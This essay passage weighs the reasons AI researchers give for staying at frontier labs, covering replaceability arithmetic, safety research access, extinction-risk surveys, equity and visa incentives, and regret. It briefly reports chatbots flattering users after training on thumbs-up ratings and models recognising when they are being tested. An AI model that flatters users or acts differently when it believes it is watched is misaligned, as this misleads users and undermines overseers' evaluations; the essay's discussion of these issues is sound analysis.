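The other common reason for staying is that someone with fewer scruples would otherwise do the job. Bernard Williams described this argument in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research along faster.

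A utilitarian, who judges an action by its total consequences, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this ignored the difference between what George does and what someone else does after George refuses. If only total consequences matter, George is as responsible for the other man's weapons as for any he makes himself, and he must abandon his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. Williams called this an attack on integrity, by which he meant acting from the commitments one lives by, and not just avoiding personal wrongdoing.

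A critic can answer that George's integrity does nothing for the people killed by the keener chemist's weapons. Williams left room for consequences to decide some cases. In a companion case, a man can save 19 prisoners by shooting one, and Williams supposed that the man probably should. But he denied that comparing the number of lives makes the answer obvious.

An engineer who trains more powerful models, as Coxon did, resembles George fairly closely. Carlsmith is less like George, because he took a job meant to make the models safer. He accepts that it could be wrong to work at a harmful institution even when the results are good, but answers that he knows safety researchers at AI companies, including Hubinger, whose choice seems right to him. He is honestly reporting an intuition, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

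### Putting numbers on replaceability

The argument that someone else would do the work is not enough to justify staying, even for someone who cares only about consequences. If an engineer's work does 100 units of harm and a replacement's would do 90, leaving prevents 10 units.

Now suppose that staying gives the engineer a chance, p, of preventing a separate harm of 100 units. The expected result of staying is 100 − 100p, which is lower than 90 only if p is more than 10%. The threshold depends on how good a substitute the company can find:

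| Harm the replacement would do | Harm prevented by leaving | Chance needed to justify staying |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | More than 50% |
| 90 | 10 | More than 10% |
| 99 | 1 | More than 1% |
| 120 | −20 | None |

The bottom row is George's case, in which the replacement does more harm, so refusing makes things worse. In the top row, the engineer is hard to replace and needs a great deal of influence to justify staying. This is awkward for talented people, who often believe both that anyone could do their job and that nobody else could do as much good in it. Both beliefs can be true if the job is routine and the influence depends on who holds it, but each needs its own evidence.

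The chance also has to be in addition to the replacement's. If the new engineer would have a 4% chance of preventing the same harm, the person deciding whether to stay needs a chance of more than 14%.

The calculation so far leaves out the good that a resignation itself can do. If quitting in public gives a 5% chance of preventing the 100-unit harm, the original threshold rises from 10% to 15%. But nobody can predict how many people a public resignation will reach. Coxon's post passed 100 million views, Jan Leike's similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's letter reached about a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon left. He adds that people may have taken the warning more seriously simply because they kept seeing it.

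The calculation also changes if many people reason the same way. Suppose 50 engineers each do 100 units of harm, and all of them stay because each works out that leaving alone would prevent only 10 units. If they left together, the company might run out of good candidates, so that the replacements did only 40% as much harm. Total harm would then fall from 5,000 units to 2,000, a reduction of 3,000, whereas the 50 individual estimates add up to only 500. Staying can also work better when many people object together, because managers who ignore one objector may give way to a large group, as Google did over Maven.

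Carlsmith considers a version of this problem for companies. If all of them would be better off stopping, perhaps each should act as it wants the others to act. He replies that some competitors plan to keep going whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This seems right about determined rivals but is less convincing about colleagues in one laboratory, who share many beliefs and could talk to each other.

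People also estimate their own influence, and they have reasons to overestimate it. An engineer who believes that staying gives them a 20% chance of preventing the harm expects 80 units of harm if they stay and 90 if they leave. If the true chance is 5%, the expected harm from staying is 95 units, 5 more than from leaving. The engineer may never discover the mistake, because when a harm doesn't happen, it is hard to tell who prevented it.

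### A more careful company in the lead

Many at Anthropic worry that another company would take its place. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm because it is unusually likely to study frightening behaviour in its models, share what it finds and support sensible regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. But he acknowledges that this thought experiment depends on what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead, and that the company may have drawn too many safety-minded people away from everywhere else.

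NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* describes how each company distrusts its rivals' judgement and concludes that it had better build the technology first. Coxon told Axios that he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI and later joined Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

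The argument holds only if the careful company stays careful even when that hurts its business, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models and suffered for it. But its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models, had included a commitment that applied regardless of what others did, and The Next Web recounts that Anthropic abandoned it in February 2026. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. The bill would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one particular court that a risk was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose their own power to halt a dangerous model.

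Anthropic could answer that a badly designed brake on AI development might also do harm, and that a company that falls far behind loses its influence. Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay quoted Holden Karnofsky, who was speaking only for himself, on when to stop. Karnofsky would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might persuade governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh. This is sensible, but it gives employees no fixed point for deciding that the company has gone too far. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic, thought AI development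 needed real government oversight.

A careful company may lose users to a more flattering rival, as OpenAI's leaders feared in their "Code Orange" memo. But if it starts flattering users to keep them, it gives up what made it better for them than the rival.

### Access to the newest models

Some researchers stay because they think they can't make a dangerous technology safe from a distance. NDTV compares this to spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without flying them. Carlsmith had written about AI from outside for years and wanted to see how his ideas would work in practice.

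A critic's essay, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, replies that safety work inside AI companies makes things worse. Its points include:

- Engineers make models more complex, and connect them to more things, faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products.
- Research into dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
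- Competition pulls companies towards commercial work, as when OpenAI partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT.

RLHF is the best example of the second point, since Christiano developed it partly for safety and it also helped companies sell chatbots. But the objection applies less to some safety research. Testing whether a model will deceive its users gives the company less to sell than training the model to follow instructions better.

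Researchers have done much of the work on approval without a job at an AI company. Cheng and colleagues, who worked at universities, tested 11 leading models. Micah Carroll helped show what a chatbot learns from simulated thumbs-ups, using a small open model, before he went to work on misalignment at OpenAI. The July letter lists him there. Inside access matters more for studying what happens to real users. OpenAI's researchers could study more than 3 million conversations, and only insiders could have objected to the flattering version of ChatGPT before its release.

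The reason would become much stronger if companies kept their best models to themselves, because then nobody outside could study the most dangerous systems and the public would have to rely on people the companies pay. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind says in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* that people should certainly distrust her, because the lab pays her.

### "The risk is smaller than critics say"

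An employee who thinks the danger is remote faces no dilemma about staying. Many serious researchers put the chance of extinction far below Hubinger's figure, and The Next Web notes that some put it at effectively zero. They doubt that current methods will lead to the kind of AI he fears.

Surveys do not support calling the worry a fringe view, though. Nolan reports that the typical respondent to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. SMARTmania reports a median of 10% and an average of 18% among 1,489 respondents to the group's December 2024 survey. Only about a tenth of those contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The answers are also opinions about something that has never happened, so a higher median does not mean the danger has been measured more accurately.

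A low estimate may not settle the matter either. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 80 million deaths. People who reject such calculations usually say the 1% figure is unsupported, which is fair, but a reassuring figure is unsupported too. Hubinger and Carlsmith can't use this defence at all, given the numbers they have published.

Companies have data on flattery and dependence. An employee can reasonably say that most people come to no harm, since OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in well under 1% of users. But ChatGPT is so widely used that even that share is hundreds of thousands of people.

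### "Adults may choose what they like"

Some of OpenAI's staff defended Replika in 2020 by arguing that adults should decide for themselves. This is probably the best reason for working on a product that others call manipulative. An engineer needs a good justification for removing something people value, even if the engineer thinks it is bad for them.

People's choice of a flattering model justifies less when they don't realise it is flattering them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often thought the flattering model was objective, so they had not agreed to flattery in exchange for comfort. Flattery can also harm people who had no say in the choice, such as someone whose partner becomes less willing to apologise after talking to a chatbot.

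A defender could accept both points and ask for better information. A company could let adults switch on a clearly labelled "supportive" personality that warns them it will agree too readily. That respects choice more than training every user's model on thumbs-ups, which lets one person's ratings change the answers someone else gets. This option would not be enough for teenagers or for a person in the middle of a delusion.

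Building superintelligence this way is indefensible, because most of the people it might kill are not customers of the companies building it. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, but he went to work for one that he believes is doing so.

### Reasons people seldom give

Carlsmith was unusually open about money. He decided to accept Anthropic's shares for now, although he knew they would lose value if the company gave up sales for safety. He wanted to donate some of the money, but he also mentioned security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave. A commenter put current offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

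An Anthropic employee replied that their shares hardly affected their judgement. They could not remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They suspected they were influenced more by other things, such as their social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another commenter answered that failing to notice a bias is poor evidence of not having one.

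Giving the shares away doesn't remove the problem. By one employee's account, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of stock that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their holding. Someone with $4 million in shares who pledges half sends $8 million to charity. That person may care even more about the share price than a colleague who plans to sell their shares to buy a house.

Anthropic seems aware of the danger. It asks job candidates about putting its mission ahead of its future share price, and Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons, according to Axios. An interview question is a limited safeguard, since applicants can guess the right answer.

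All this is good evidence that the financial incentive exists, but much weaker evidence that it keeps people in their jobs. Kokotajlo and Coxon were both willing to lose shares, but people who stay for the money don't usually say so. If vesting matters, resignations should bunch just after shares vest, which the companies could check quickly.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with a journalist who covers AI researchers, lists another financial motive, the researchers' wish to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass". A person with this fear has more reason to stay as the technology becomes more alarming.

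Visas are probably one reason some researchers stay. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who leaves a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or go home. Researchers with rare skills can find a sponsor quickly, but it may well be another AI company. The visa would then make it easier to change employers than to leave the industry. This is a guess about AI staff, since the evidence that visas discourage objections comes from engineers elsewhere, in the survey by Widder, Zhen and colleagues.

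Americans also tend to get health insurance through their employers. In 1994 the economist Brigitte Madrian estimated that this cut voluntary departures among insured workers by about a quarter, though later estimates varied. The prospect of losing coverage is unlikely to keep a healthy researcher who earns half a million dollars a year from leaving. It could matter more to someone with a sick child, or to the lower-paid staff who write policies and review harmful conversations.

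Friendship is harder to measure than either and may be a stronger influence. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay cited an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something distorts a person's judgement more than owning shares does. Carlsmith shared some of this concern. He had published his main views before he joined, so that he and others could see whether they changed, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues. He reasonably would not promise to learn nothing from those colleagues, so if he later changed his mind, the cause could be either evidence or the influence of the people around him.

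People may also stay because they get used to what once worried them. Coxon said that models recognising when someone is testing them had once sounded like science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The same could happen with flattery if each model praises users slightly more than the last and the team compares it only with the one before. Habituation is a plausible explanation for staying, but it is almost impossible to prove because people who had got used to the problem would say they had calmed down.

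### Regret

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He regretted the work more than his years at Google, and he worried mainly about AI's future power.

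Chamath Palihapitiya, who led Facebook's efforts to gain users until 2011, told an audience at Stanford in 2017 that he felt "tremendous guilt" about the habits Facebook had helped to create, such as seeking approval through hearts, likes and thumbs-ups. After the remark made headlines, he said he still believed Facebook was a force for good.

Public expressions of regret at leaving are harder to find. The closest case in the study by Widder and colleagues is the engineer who later wished he had taken a contract and done it badly. Béjar might have protected his tools for bullied teenagers by staying at Facebook, or he might have lost the same arguments a few years earlier.

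These accounts are a biased sample. People who regret staying usually say so after they have left, when their shares have vested and they no longer need the job. Those who regret leaving may want to be hired again, and have little to gain from saying publicly that their protest was a mistake.
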